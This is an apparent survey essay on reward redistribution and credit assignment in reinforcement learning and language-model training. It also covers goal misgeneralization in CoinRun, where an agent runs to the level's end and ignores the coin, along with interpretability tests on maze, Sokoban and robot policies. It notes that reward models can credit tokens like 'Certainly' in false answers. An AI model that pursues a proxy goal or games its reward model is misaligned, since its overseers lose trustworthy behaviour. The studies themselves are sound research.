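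The credits can even be backwards. Suppose a redistribution adds 50 to the reward for going at once and subtracts 50 at the end of the same trip. Going at once now looks like a very good decision, but the trip's total hasn't changed and charging is still the best policy. Patil and colleagues likewise write that alignment errors in their own method may slow learning but leave the best policies unchanged. This protects the agent from bad credits, at least in theory, but it also means that the guarantee is no evidence that the credits are right.

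Spreading an episode's return evenly over its steps can work very well, so fast learning does not prove that a redistribution credits the right actions. In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020) give each action in each state the average return of all past episodes that included it. On simulated robots that received their whole reward at the end of the episode, their agents learned faster than agents whose rewards came from a network trained to split the return, an approach they group with RUDDER. The same algorithm without redistribution learned nothing useful.

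This method averages over episodes, so it doesn't preserve each episode's total reward. In the courier's half-and-half data, the averages for a charged trip that delivers are 5.3, 7.6 and 9. Dividing each by the number of steps, three, and adding the results gives a total of 7.3 instead of 9. The theorem about best policies therefore doesn't cover the method, and Gangwani and colleagues leave a convergence proof for future work.

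Ren, Guo and colleagues explain in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) why learned credits can be unreliable. A program that learns to split returns into a reward for every step has only one return per episode to learn from, so many different splits fit the data. If the courier charges after every order, for example, the program could divide the expected return of 7.6 between the order and the charging in any proportion. Some splits that fit the returns perfectly are little help to the agent.

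Their own method has a network predict the return R of an episode with T steps from a random sample of K steps. It minimizes the average of

(R − (T/K) × sum of the predicted rewards for the K steps)²

When K equals T, the network only has to make the rewards add up to the return. With a smaller K, the prediction is good only if every sample of K steps gives nearly the same total, so the formula also penalizes differences between the rewards within an episode. When K is 1 and all episodes are equally long, the best solution is the even spreading of Gangwani and colleagues, divided by T. Ren and colleagues report that this penalty was crucial to performance. The agents thus learned better partly because the formula pushed the network to give all steps similar credit, which is the opposite of singling out the decisive step.

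RUDDER can train an agent well before its predictions are accurate. Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that RUDDER had solved The Choice while the LSTM's errors were still too large for an agent to learn directly from its predictions. It was enough for the LSTM to locate roughly where the expected return jumps.

Researchers therefore need to test the credits separately, in a task where they can calculate the correct differences between Q-values. In the courier's half-and-half data, the correct credits for a charged trip that delivers are 5.3, 2.3 and 1.4. Spreading the total evenly gives 3, 3 and 3, which would fail the test however quickly the robot learned.

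## Redistribution by causal models, Shapley values and segments of language-model reasoning

Redistributing reward can speed up learning even if it doesn't credit the steps that mattered. Some later methods therefore tie the credits to something people could check, such as a causal graph, a comparison with other actions or a written explanation.

### Learning what causes a hidden reward

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every step has its own reward but that the agent sees only the total. (They are not the group behind CausalXRL.) Their method, Generative Return Decomposition (GRD), learns the hidden rewards together with the features that cause them:

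r_t = g(m_s ⊙ s_t, m_a ⊙ a_t, noise)

The masks m_s and m_a are lists of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies item by item, so only features with a 1 reach the reward function g. Training fits the rewards so that they sum to the observed return. Other masks mark which features influence the next state. The agent then learns its policy from only the features that matter for the reward.

For the courier, GRD would ideally assign −1 to charging, 10 to delivery and −4 to towing, and draw no arrow from the warehouse lamp. RUDDER's ideal credit for charging was +2.3 when the robot charged on half of its trips, because RUDDER measures the change in expected return. GRD's credit for charging is negative, even though charging is the right choice, because it shows only where the reward arises. The agent still has to learn that charging leads to deliveries.

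Zhang and colleagues prove that the hidden reward function, the causal structure and the dynamics are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them. The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state, that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that no causal effects cancel out exactly. *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes similar assumptions for a method that observes every reward. With observed rewards, conditional independence tests like those in Yu and colleagues' causal world model would reveal what directly affects the reward, but they cannot test a hidden reward directly.

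Identification can fail in the courier example. Suppose the state on arrival records whether the robot charged. Charging could give −1, with 10 for a delivery and −4 for towing. Or charging could give +2, with 7 for a delivery by a charged robot and −7 for towing one. A charged trip returns 9 or −5 in both versions, so no number of complete trips could distinguish them, but trips that ended right after charging would. Without such trips, a preference for fewer arrows would select the first version, in which the final reward doesn't depend on the battery, but this preference is an assumption about the environment. The theorem can therefore hold only where the data can distinguish such alternatives.

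Zhang and colleagues compared the credits with known answers. The causal graph that GRD learned had no arrows to the reward from state features that the simulator doesn't use, though it had some redundant arrows elsewhere. They also plotted the redistributed rewards against the true ones. These comparisons are more informative about the credits than the finding that agents learned better with GRD than with earlier methods, because evenly spread rewards can also help agents learn.

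*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) uses a causal graph to divide a weekly reward among twelve decisions about how to encourage someone to be active. The program observes the person's steps after each decision, but the person might have taken some of those steps anyway, and counting them would give the decision too much credit. The program therefore first estimates by regression how many steps the action added. It then uses this estimate instead of the raw count to predict each decision's share of the reward, and fits the shares so that they add up to the weekly total.

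### Shapley values: what if the other actions had changed too?

An action's effect often depends on other actions. For example, picking up a key is useless unless the agent later opens the door. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among players by adding them to a group one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the result.

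Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, treat the actions of one episode as the players. For a group Z of actions, f(Z) is the observed return minus the return if a baseline policy had chosen the actions in Z. With T actions in the episode, the credit for action t is:

φ_t = Σ_Z [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)]

The sum runs over all groups Z that leave out action t, and |Z| is the size of the group. An action that never changes the outcome gets zero credit, and the credits add up to the observed return minus the return with every action replaced.

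Their main example separates skill from luck. The agent's first action leads to one of two paths. On the skill path, the right last action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. On the luck path, a coin toss decides between 1 and 0, whatever the agent does. If the agent and the baseline both act at random, and replacing the last action doesn't affect the coin, the formula gives these credits:

| Episode | Return | First action | Last action |
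|---|---|---|---|
| Skill path, right last action | 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Skill path, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| Luck path, coin wins | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Luck path, coin loses | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

On the luck path, the last action correctly gets no credit. Li and colleagues also report that, of the methods they compared, only theirs gives the first action more credit in a successful skill episode than on the luck path. This is true on average, because the luck path's credits of 0.25 and −0.25 cancel out. The method removes luck only from the average credit, so in a single lucky win, choosing the luck path still gets twice the credit that choosing the skill path gets in a successful episode.

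### Replaying an episode

To calculate f(Z), Li and colleagues reset a simulator to the start of the episode and run it again. As long as the state and action match the original episode, the simulator reuses the original outcomes. Once they differ, it draws new random outcomes. Li and colleagues point out that any Markov decision process has a causal model with this property. But that model may not be the correct one, and Lally and colleagues warned that different models of the same process can give different counterfactuals.

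The difference can be large for a single trip. Suppose the courier charges on half of its trips, and one charged trip fails for a return of −5. In half of the replays, the courier charges again and the program reuses the failure. In the other half, it leaves without charging and the program draws a new trip, with an average return of 3.0. Charging's credit is therefore −5 − (0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 3.0) = −4. If the trip stayed just as hard, the courier would also have failed without charging, for a return of −4, and charging's credit would be only −0.5. Over many charged trips, however, both versions give an average credit of 2.3, which is RUDDER's ideal credit.

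An example in the paper's appendix also conflicts with the replay rule. The return is 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if the agent takes a certain action. Li and colleagues state that the action's effect is 1 with no variance, which requires the coin to land the same way whether or not the agent takes the action. But the replay rule requires a new toss, so half of the comparisons would be off by 100.

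### What the equivalence results guarantee

According to Li and colleagues, replacing the rewards with these credits leaves the best policies unchanged. This is true if the baseline is fixed, because subtracting the same amount from every policy's return doesn't change how the policies rank. But during training, they use the agent's current policy as its own baseline. The expected total credit is then 0 for every policy, so maximizing it would not favour any of them. The guarantee therefore holds only if the baseline is frozen during each update.

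They also state that the average policy-gradient update, which makes well-credited actions more likely, stays the same when each action is weighted by its own credit. Their skill path is a counterexample. The right last action earns 1 more than the wrong one, but their credits differ by only 0.75, so the update for that decision is a quarter too small, though it still points in the right direction. The update does stay the same if every action is weighted by the whole episode's credit, but then dividing the credit among the actions makes no difference.

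Li and colleagues argue separately that the individual credits are correct by proving that the Shapley value satisfies four conditions, such as giving no credit to actions that don't affect the outcome. This proof also takes the causal model as given.

The method needs a simulator that can be reset, which rules out most real-world settings. Li and colleagues tested it on small artificial tasks against ten other methods, including RUDDER. In a 100-step version of the skill-and-luck task, several of these did as well or better when the rewards had no noise, but the Shapley method did best when they were noisy. In another task, where only the first of 100 actions mattered and the rewards were very noisy, the Shapley method succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and about 5% for PPO. In a third, the agent had to resist a tempting shortcut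 at every step. The Shapley method needed fewer episodes than the others, but not fewer simulated steps in total, because it replayed each episode 16 times.

In a test in DoorKey, a small grid world, the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. When credit is measured against a random baseline, all the steps get nearly equal credit, because a mistake at any of them would usually lead to failure. When it is measured against a baseline that can already walk to the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none. A reader therefore can't interpret the credits without knowing which baseline was used.

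### Explanatory World Models: a language model names the causes

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) give the record of an episode to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ask it to identify the earlier events that contributed to each outcome and assign each event a weight between 0 and 1. They call the explainer an Explanatory World Model. The method needs neither a simulator nor a learned causal graph.

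The named events form a graph, and a separate program passes the reward back along it:

1. It starts at an event that received a reward.
2. It drops causes whose weight is below a threshold and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It divides the reward among these causes in proportion to their weights.
4. It repeats this for each cause that has an explanation of its own, up to a set number of steps back.

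Redistribution never changes the total reward. In one episode of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, the agent received 4 points at the end: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. When the program traced causes one step back, it moved the points to these three achievements. When it traced them two steps back, it also credited placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, which had no rewards of their own but made later achievements possible. Wood received about 1.6 to 1.8 points in such episodes because the language model named it as a cause several times.

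Rescaling the weights discards the language model's uncertainty. If the model identifies a single cause with a weight of 0.2, and this is above the threshold, that event gets the whole reward, just as it would with a weight of 0.9. If the model wrongly identified the warehouse lamp as the only cause of a delivery, the lamp would get the whole reward and the total would still be correct.

### Are the explanations tested?

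Corcoll and colleagues report no experiment in which they remove a cause named by the language model and check whether the outcome changes. In one version of their prompt, they tell the model to consider whether the outcome would be less expected without an event, but the answer is still the model's judgement.

Their strongest indirect evidence comes from WordCraft, a game in which players combine items according to recipes. On the harder tasks, agents trained with the language model's explanations scored almost as well as agents trained with the true recipes instead, while PPO scored little better than chance. The explanations must have been good enough to learn from, although the researchers don't report how many of the arrows were correct.

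In Crafter, agents also learned better than those trained with PPO or LaRe, an earlier method in which a language model helps build a model of the reward. With episodes of up to 1,000 steps, they scored about twice as much as those trained with LaRe.

Corcoll and colleagues came closer to testing an explanation in a simulated video service, where users leave if the recommendations become repetitive. The explainer produced a rule against any video that shares a tag with one of the last five. The researchers enforced this rule, then extended it to the whole session:

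| Videos allowed | Return | Videos per session |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.77 | 8.1 |
| No tag shared with the last five | 6.74 | 12.3 |
| No tag shared with any earlier video | 13.25 | 30 |
| According to the simulator's true rule | 15.65 | 30 |

The explanation was partly right, since acting on it made sessions longer, but five videos were too few. The experiment blocked actions instead of redistributing reward, and Corcoll and colleagues warn against treating its results as evidence for redistribution.

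Other results suggest that how well an agent learns is a poor measure of whether an explanation is true. In a test with film ratings, the language model saw only a session's total reward and divided it among the films. Agents learned better from its guesses than from the actual reward for each film, so the guesses can't have helped simply by recovering those rewards. They may have compensated for errors in the rating model used for training, since the researchers used a different one for evaluation.

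The guesses also depended on the language model's prior knowledge. Agents did worse when the researchers replaced the film titles with anonymous labels. In an anonymized video test, agents trained on the guesses did worse than agents that received every reward directly. An explainer that relies on general knowledge may do well with films or pickaxes but fare badly in an unfamiliar environment.

For an industrial recommender system, Corcoll and colleagues used the explanations to define the reward itself. A recommendation received more reward if the language model linked it to more of the user's later actions. After reinforcement learning, the system reproduced 3.75 times as many of the logged recommendations as before. A false causal link does more harm here than in redistribution because it changes what the system is trained to maximize, not just when the reward arrives.

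### RED: credit for each token

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When developers train a model on human preferences, a second network, the reward model, usually gives the finished answer a single score. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the same reward model to score the answer after every token. Each token's credit is the change in the score:

credit_t = score(prompt, tokens up to t) − score(prompt, tokens up to t − 1)

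In their example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse, and the answer begins with "Yes". The full answer scores 0.8, and "Yes" gets the most credit. If the prompt alone scored −0.2 and the score rose to 0.5 after "Yes", that token would get 0.7 and the rest of the answer 0.3. The credits would add up to 1.0, not 0.8, because they measure the rise from the prompt's score. That score is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is best.

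RED resembles RUDDER, but RUDDER trains its network to predict the final return at every step. RED uses a reward model trained on comparisons between complete answers, so the model's score for a partial answer need not predict the final score. RED's redistribution leaves the best policy unchanged even if these intermediate scores are meaningless.

Researchers tested RED by training three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In question answering, RED consistently raised the answers' reward-model scores and GPT-4 ratings, although the gains were smaller with a simpler algorithm than with PPO. An earlier method that divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO. These results concern the finished answers and don't test whether the right tokens received credit.

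A token's credit also measures its effect on the reward model's score, which may differ from its effect on the answer's quality. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers that open with "Certainly", that word will get credit even in a false answer.

### RREDCoT: credit for segments of reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in training they often receive a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to divide this credit among segments of the reasoning.

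The program first splits the text at markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighbouring segments where the model's prediction of the next token was most certain, until the desired number remains. After each segment, it calculates the probability that the model would give the reference answer if it stopped there, and the probability that it would continue with the reference solution from the dataset. A segment's credit is the change in the sum of these probabilities. The model only has to process existing text, which is much faster than writing new continuations.

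An invented problem with a one-line reference solution shows the calculation:

| Point in the reasoning | Reference answer | Reference solution | Credit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first segment | 0.10 | 0.05 | – | – |
| After setting up the equation | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 12% |
| After the key substitution | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 76% |
| After checking the result | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 12% |

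The reference solution stands in for all the ways of reaching the right answer, so the estimate is too low when other solutions exist. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the credits could even be nonsensical if a problem has several very different solutions. For example, if the reference solution uses algebra, a good step towards a geometric proof could make the algebraic solution less likely and so get negative credit.

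Negative credits cause another problem. To keep the total return the same, the shares must add up to 1. In their larger experiment, Ielanskyi and colleagues divided the credits by the sum of their absolute values. Credits of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2 then become shares of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.2. These add up to only 0.6, so RUDDER's theorem no longer applies. In a smaller experiment, they used a formula that makes every share positive, so even a harmful segment of a successful attempt gets some reward.

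The training formula multiplies each share by the score for the whole attempt, which is negative when the attempt did worse than the rest of its group. Taken literally, the formula then most strongly discourages the segments that made the right answer more likely. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe no correction for this.

The table compares RREDCoT with GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. It shows the percentage of correct answers on three years of the AIME mathematics competition and two other problem sets.

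| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better than GRPO in four of the five tests, but most of the gains were small. An AIME exam has 30 questions, so with eight attempts at each, the gap on the 2024 exam is 14 correct answers out of 240. Both methods trained for 500 steps, but runs with RREDCoT took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and GRPO might have narrowed the gap with the same amount.

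Ielanskyi and colleagues tested RREDCoT's credits more directly. They had a model write one solution to each problem in MATH-500, cut each solution into up to 40 segments, and generated 20 new continuations from every cut. The share of correct continuations estimates the chance of a right answer from that point. The credits correlated fairly well with changes in this estimate, especially late in the reasoning. Computing them took about 0.3 hours of processor time, compared with 80 for generating the continuations.

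### Why did the model write that segment?

A segment's credit can't be the reason the model wrote it, because the calculation uses the reference answer, which the model had not seen. Correcting an error in the answer key would change the credits but not how the model produced the text. Ielanskyi and colleagues found such errors in one training set, where almost all the easy-looking problems that were marked "hard" and lacked a worked solution had wrong reference answers. On those problems, a correct step towards the true answer could get negative credit.

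Ielanskyi and colleagues similarly distinguish credit assignment, which concerns what contributed to the reward, from attribution, which concerns what contributed to the text. They tested two attribution methods on the same solutions. One measured how much each segment affected the probability of the text that followed, and the other measured how sensitive the model's output was to each segment. These two methods agreed closely with each other, whereas RREDCoT was most similar to the continuation test. A remark such as "Wait, let me check" might strongly influence what the model writes next without changing its chance of a right answer.

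Credits help to explain a later version of the model, because if training rewards a kind of step, the model will probably take it more often. This explains how training changed the model's tendencies, but it doesn't identify what in a particular problem prompted the step.

Even the claim that a step raised the chance of success needs a valid comparison. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, researchers must restore the situation just before the step, run both the actual step and an alternative, and handle everything after it the same way in both runs. Scores from reward models and language-model judges are only proxies until somebody checks them against such comparisons. By this standard, Ielanskyi and colleagues' continuation test is a partial check, and the causes named by Corcoll and colleagues' explainer remain mostly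 unchecked.

Restoring the situation is harder for agents that use websites and other tools, because the written record may leave out something important. The survey proves that such a record may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent uses one search tool on weekdays and another at weekends, always succeeds, and doesn't record the day. The weekday tool might work every day while the weekend tool fails on weekdays, or the weekend tool might work every day while the weekday tool fails at weekends. The records would be identical, but the weekday tool is better in the first case and worse in the second.

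## What the three methods leave unexplained inside a deep network

Identical records can also leave it unclear what an agent is trying to reach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

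The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its training rewarded.

Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment in a paper that promotes their own remedy. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin visible behind it.

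More varied training levels largely fix the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed far fewer coins when just 2% of its training levels had randomly placed ones. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. The reward function was the same in all these versions, so nobody could have told the agents apart by reading it.

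### The actor and the critic learned different goals

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic share most of one network. To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

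The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. The actor kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had learned the same goal as the critic, it would have stopped there or come back. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although the reward was for the coin.

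The area behind the wall didn't exist in training, so this test shows how the two outputs extrapolate. They may have matched on every level the agent was trained on.

### What the three methods would have shown

Langosco and colleagues do not report using the three methods in this experiment, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work. An engineer might ask why the agent runs right, first on a training level and then on a level where the coin is behind the agent.

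To build an action influence model, a person would probably draw arrows from running right to the distance from the coin, and from there to collecting it. On a training level, the model's explanation would be that the agent runs right to get the coin. If the program had fitted the model's equations only to training records, in which reaching the end always meant getting the coin, the explanation might stay the same after the coin moved. With equations fitted to the new levels, the model would show that going left leads to the coin. The engineer would then learn that running right was a bad choice, but not why the agent made it.

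**Reward decomposition.** CoinRun's reward has only one part, so the chart would have one bar per action, labelled "coin". With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away is worth about 9, and a well-trained critic would predict roughly that. After the coin moved, the bar would probably stay high near the end wall, because the actual critic's estimates did. It would still be labelled "coin" because the designer named the part, and no bar could be labelled "wall" or "moving right" because the reward has no such part.

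**Reward redistribution.** A network trained to predict the return on the training levels would raise its prediction each time the character got past an obstacle, so those steps would get the credit. On the new levels, it would give credit for running past the coin and then need a correction of about −10 at the end. If the engineer retrained it on the new levels, it would correctly credit the moment the character touches the coin, but the actor would still run right.

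On the training levels, all three explanations could be accurate without revealing that the agent had not learned to seek the coin. An agent that seeks the coin and one that runs right take the same actions there, so they have the same true Q-values, the same return from each reward part and the same ideal credits. An explanation calculated only from those quantities cannot distinguish the two agents.

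*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues) distinguishes between explaining an agent's decisions, the algorithm behind them and the environment. A causal graph mainly explains the environment. Reward parts describe expected results in the designer's vocabulary. A return predictor, often a separate network, shows which steps training will reinforce. Each of these explanations can be correct even when the policy responds to something the explanation leaves out.

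The designer's labels can also leave out goals from earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in mazes. Most learned one goal and then a second. The researchers tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs. After the second stage, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. A decomposition of the second stage's reward would have no component for this older preference.

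### Why actor-critic agents widen the gap

A Q-learner chooses actions by their Q-values, so even a badly labelled bar shows a number that affected the choice. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimate for the wall can be wrong while the wall has no effect on the actor's choice. The influence measure that MacGlashan and colleagues use for such agents comes from the critic, so it too can fail to show what affected the choice.

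The actor and critic also need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs to know whether that part is defective, but the critic has to predict the total reward, which also depends on how many parts are still to come.

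Garcin and colleagues measured this difference in agents trained on Procgen, a collection of games that includes CoinRun. The table shows how the information in the actor's and critic's internal features changed when they had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
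| Which action led from one state to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether one state directly followed another | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features contained more information about the particular level than the actor's did. An explanation based on the critic could therefore mention a detail of the level that had no effect on the action.

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates policy and value anyway, because sharing a network can make the policy fit its training levels too closely. Simply splitting the network works badly, since the policy then loses a signal that helps it learn useful features. The paper therefore trains the policy network to also predict each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. An explanation based on this prediction would at least come from the same network that chooses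 the action.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) shows how far the two outputs can disagree in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its network has one output for the next move and another for the expected result of the game. It is not strictly an actor-critic agent, because the move output is trained to imitate the results of a search. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the network favoured the winning move but the final output did not.

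In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network estimated a better result after the winning move than after the move it chose, so an explanation based on that estimate would have counted against its choice. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal activity to counteract this, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A learned preference for safety therefore seems to have caused most of these mistakes, and the estimated result didn't reveal it.

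### Estimates for actions the agent rarely takes

Even an accurate critic is trained on little data about the actions that "why not?" questions concern. Suppose the courier robot's actor charges after 990 of 1,000 orders and goes at once after the other 10. If the robot estimates each action's value by averaging the returns that followed it, the standard error is about 0.13 for charging and 2.2 for going at once. The true gap between the two values is 4.6, so the estimate could easily be off by half.

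More training may not help, because an actor can reduce an action's probability to almost zero, whereas a Q-learner that explores at a fixed rate keeps trying every action.

The remaining errors are also likely to favour the agent's choice. If the agent overestimates a rejected action, it tends to try the action and correct the estimate. If it underestimates the action, it keeps avoiding it, so the error can persist and explanations will tend to make the action look worse than it is.

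### Finding the goal inside a maze agent

Other researchers look for the reasons inside the policy network and test them by changing its activity. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. During training, a piece of cheese was always in the top right-hand corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances in the maze were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

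Mini and colleagues examined 128 channels halfway through the network, each a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Eleven of them were active at the location of the cheese. To test whether the agent used these eleven channels, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork between the paths to the cheese and the corner changed 40% of the time. If the cheese was in the same place, the action changed only 11% of the time.

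Changing one number out of 32,768 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game, and nobody had programmed it to plan.

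Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that the event would never happen. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that the layer stores for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

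A probe can find information that the agent doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and a pattern for the desired direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rate over 200 levels of each kind, with random patterns for comparison.

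| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random patterns | Box's route | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely. The evidence is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where the real patterns succeeded about twenty times as often as the random ones. The agent evidently used these stored routes to choose its moves, so an explanation such as "it stepped left because it planned to push this box up later" would describe the network and not just the game.

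In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a similar Sokoban agent and could read its plan directly from individual channels. Erasing what 59 such channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. They also found that the network builds its plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the paths meet.

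### Newer work on internal features

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies similar tests to robot policies that receive camera images and a written instruction. These policies are not reinforcement-learning agents, but the method addresses the same problem. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the policy's activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The method names a feature after a concept such as "gripper near the bowl" only if the concept is true almost every time the feature is active, including in new episodes.

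Ahmed and colleagues then held features that represent decisions at a high value and watched the arm. With a policy called OpenVLA, this worked for twelve of fourteen kinds of movement. The arm moved in the named direction in 92–100% of steps, compared with 0–25% before.

The features can distinguish between two reasons for the same mistake. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, the policy may have located the bowl incorrectly or chosen to close too early. If the feature for closing is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, the system reports an early decision. A reward bar could show that closing was a poor choice, but not which of the two reasons was responsible.

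Reading a network's activity can also be misleading. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small agent that could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route and took the upper one 43% of the time. They tried a common technique for changing an agent's behavior, which is to subtract the network's average activity on one route from its average activity on the other and add the difference back in. The agent still took the upper route 41% of the time. At the fork, the network receives the same input whichever route the agent then takes, so its activity is also the same. The activity differs only after the fork, when it reflects the agent's position rather than the reason for its choice.

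When Poupart and colleagues instead calculated which change in activity would make the desired action more likely at the fork, the share rose to 82%. Their result suggests that comparing an agent's successes with its failures can mislead people about the reasons for its actions.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes experiments in which selected features were silenced while robots were running. It interprets some of the results as a broad sensitivity to disturbance rather than an effect specific to the event that a feature seemed to represent. A drop in performance after a feature is silenced therefore doesn't confirm that the feature represents that event.

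Another approach is to make the policy itself readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses a small decision tree as the policy. This tree picks the agent's actions, while the trees that Madumal and colleagues fitted to their agents only imitated the policy. The goal and the lava never moved in the training level, and reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal. The agent got stuck in tests with other layouts, which confirmed this.

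### Tests that would tie the explanations to the network

Four tests could connect the three methods to what an agent does and why. Researchers have run versions of all four, though often for another purpose.

| Test | Who has done something similar |
|---|---|
| Run the alternative action in a simulator | Amitai and colleagues, to make videos; Ielanskyi and colleagues, to check credits for reasoning |
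| Compare forecasts with collected rewards, part by part | Juozapaitis and colleagues in Cliffworld; MacGlashan and colleagues in Lunar Lander |
| Change a reward part and retrain | MacGlashan and colleagues, with the penalty for falling |
| Change internal features and watch the choice | Mini and colleagues; Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues; Ahmed and colleagues |

An engineer could expose the CoinRun critic's mistake by restarting a level just after the agent has passed the coin, sending the character back to it, and comparing the score with that from running on. Going back would earn 10 and running on would earn 0. This test would correct the forecast for a rarely tried action, but it wouldn't show why the actor ran on.

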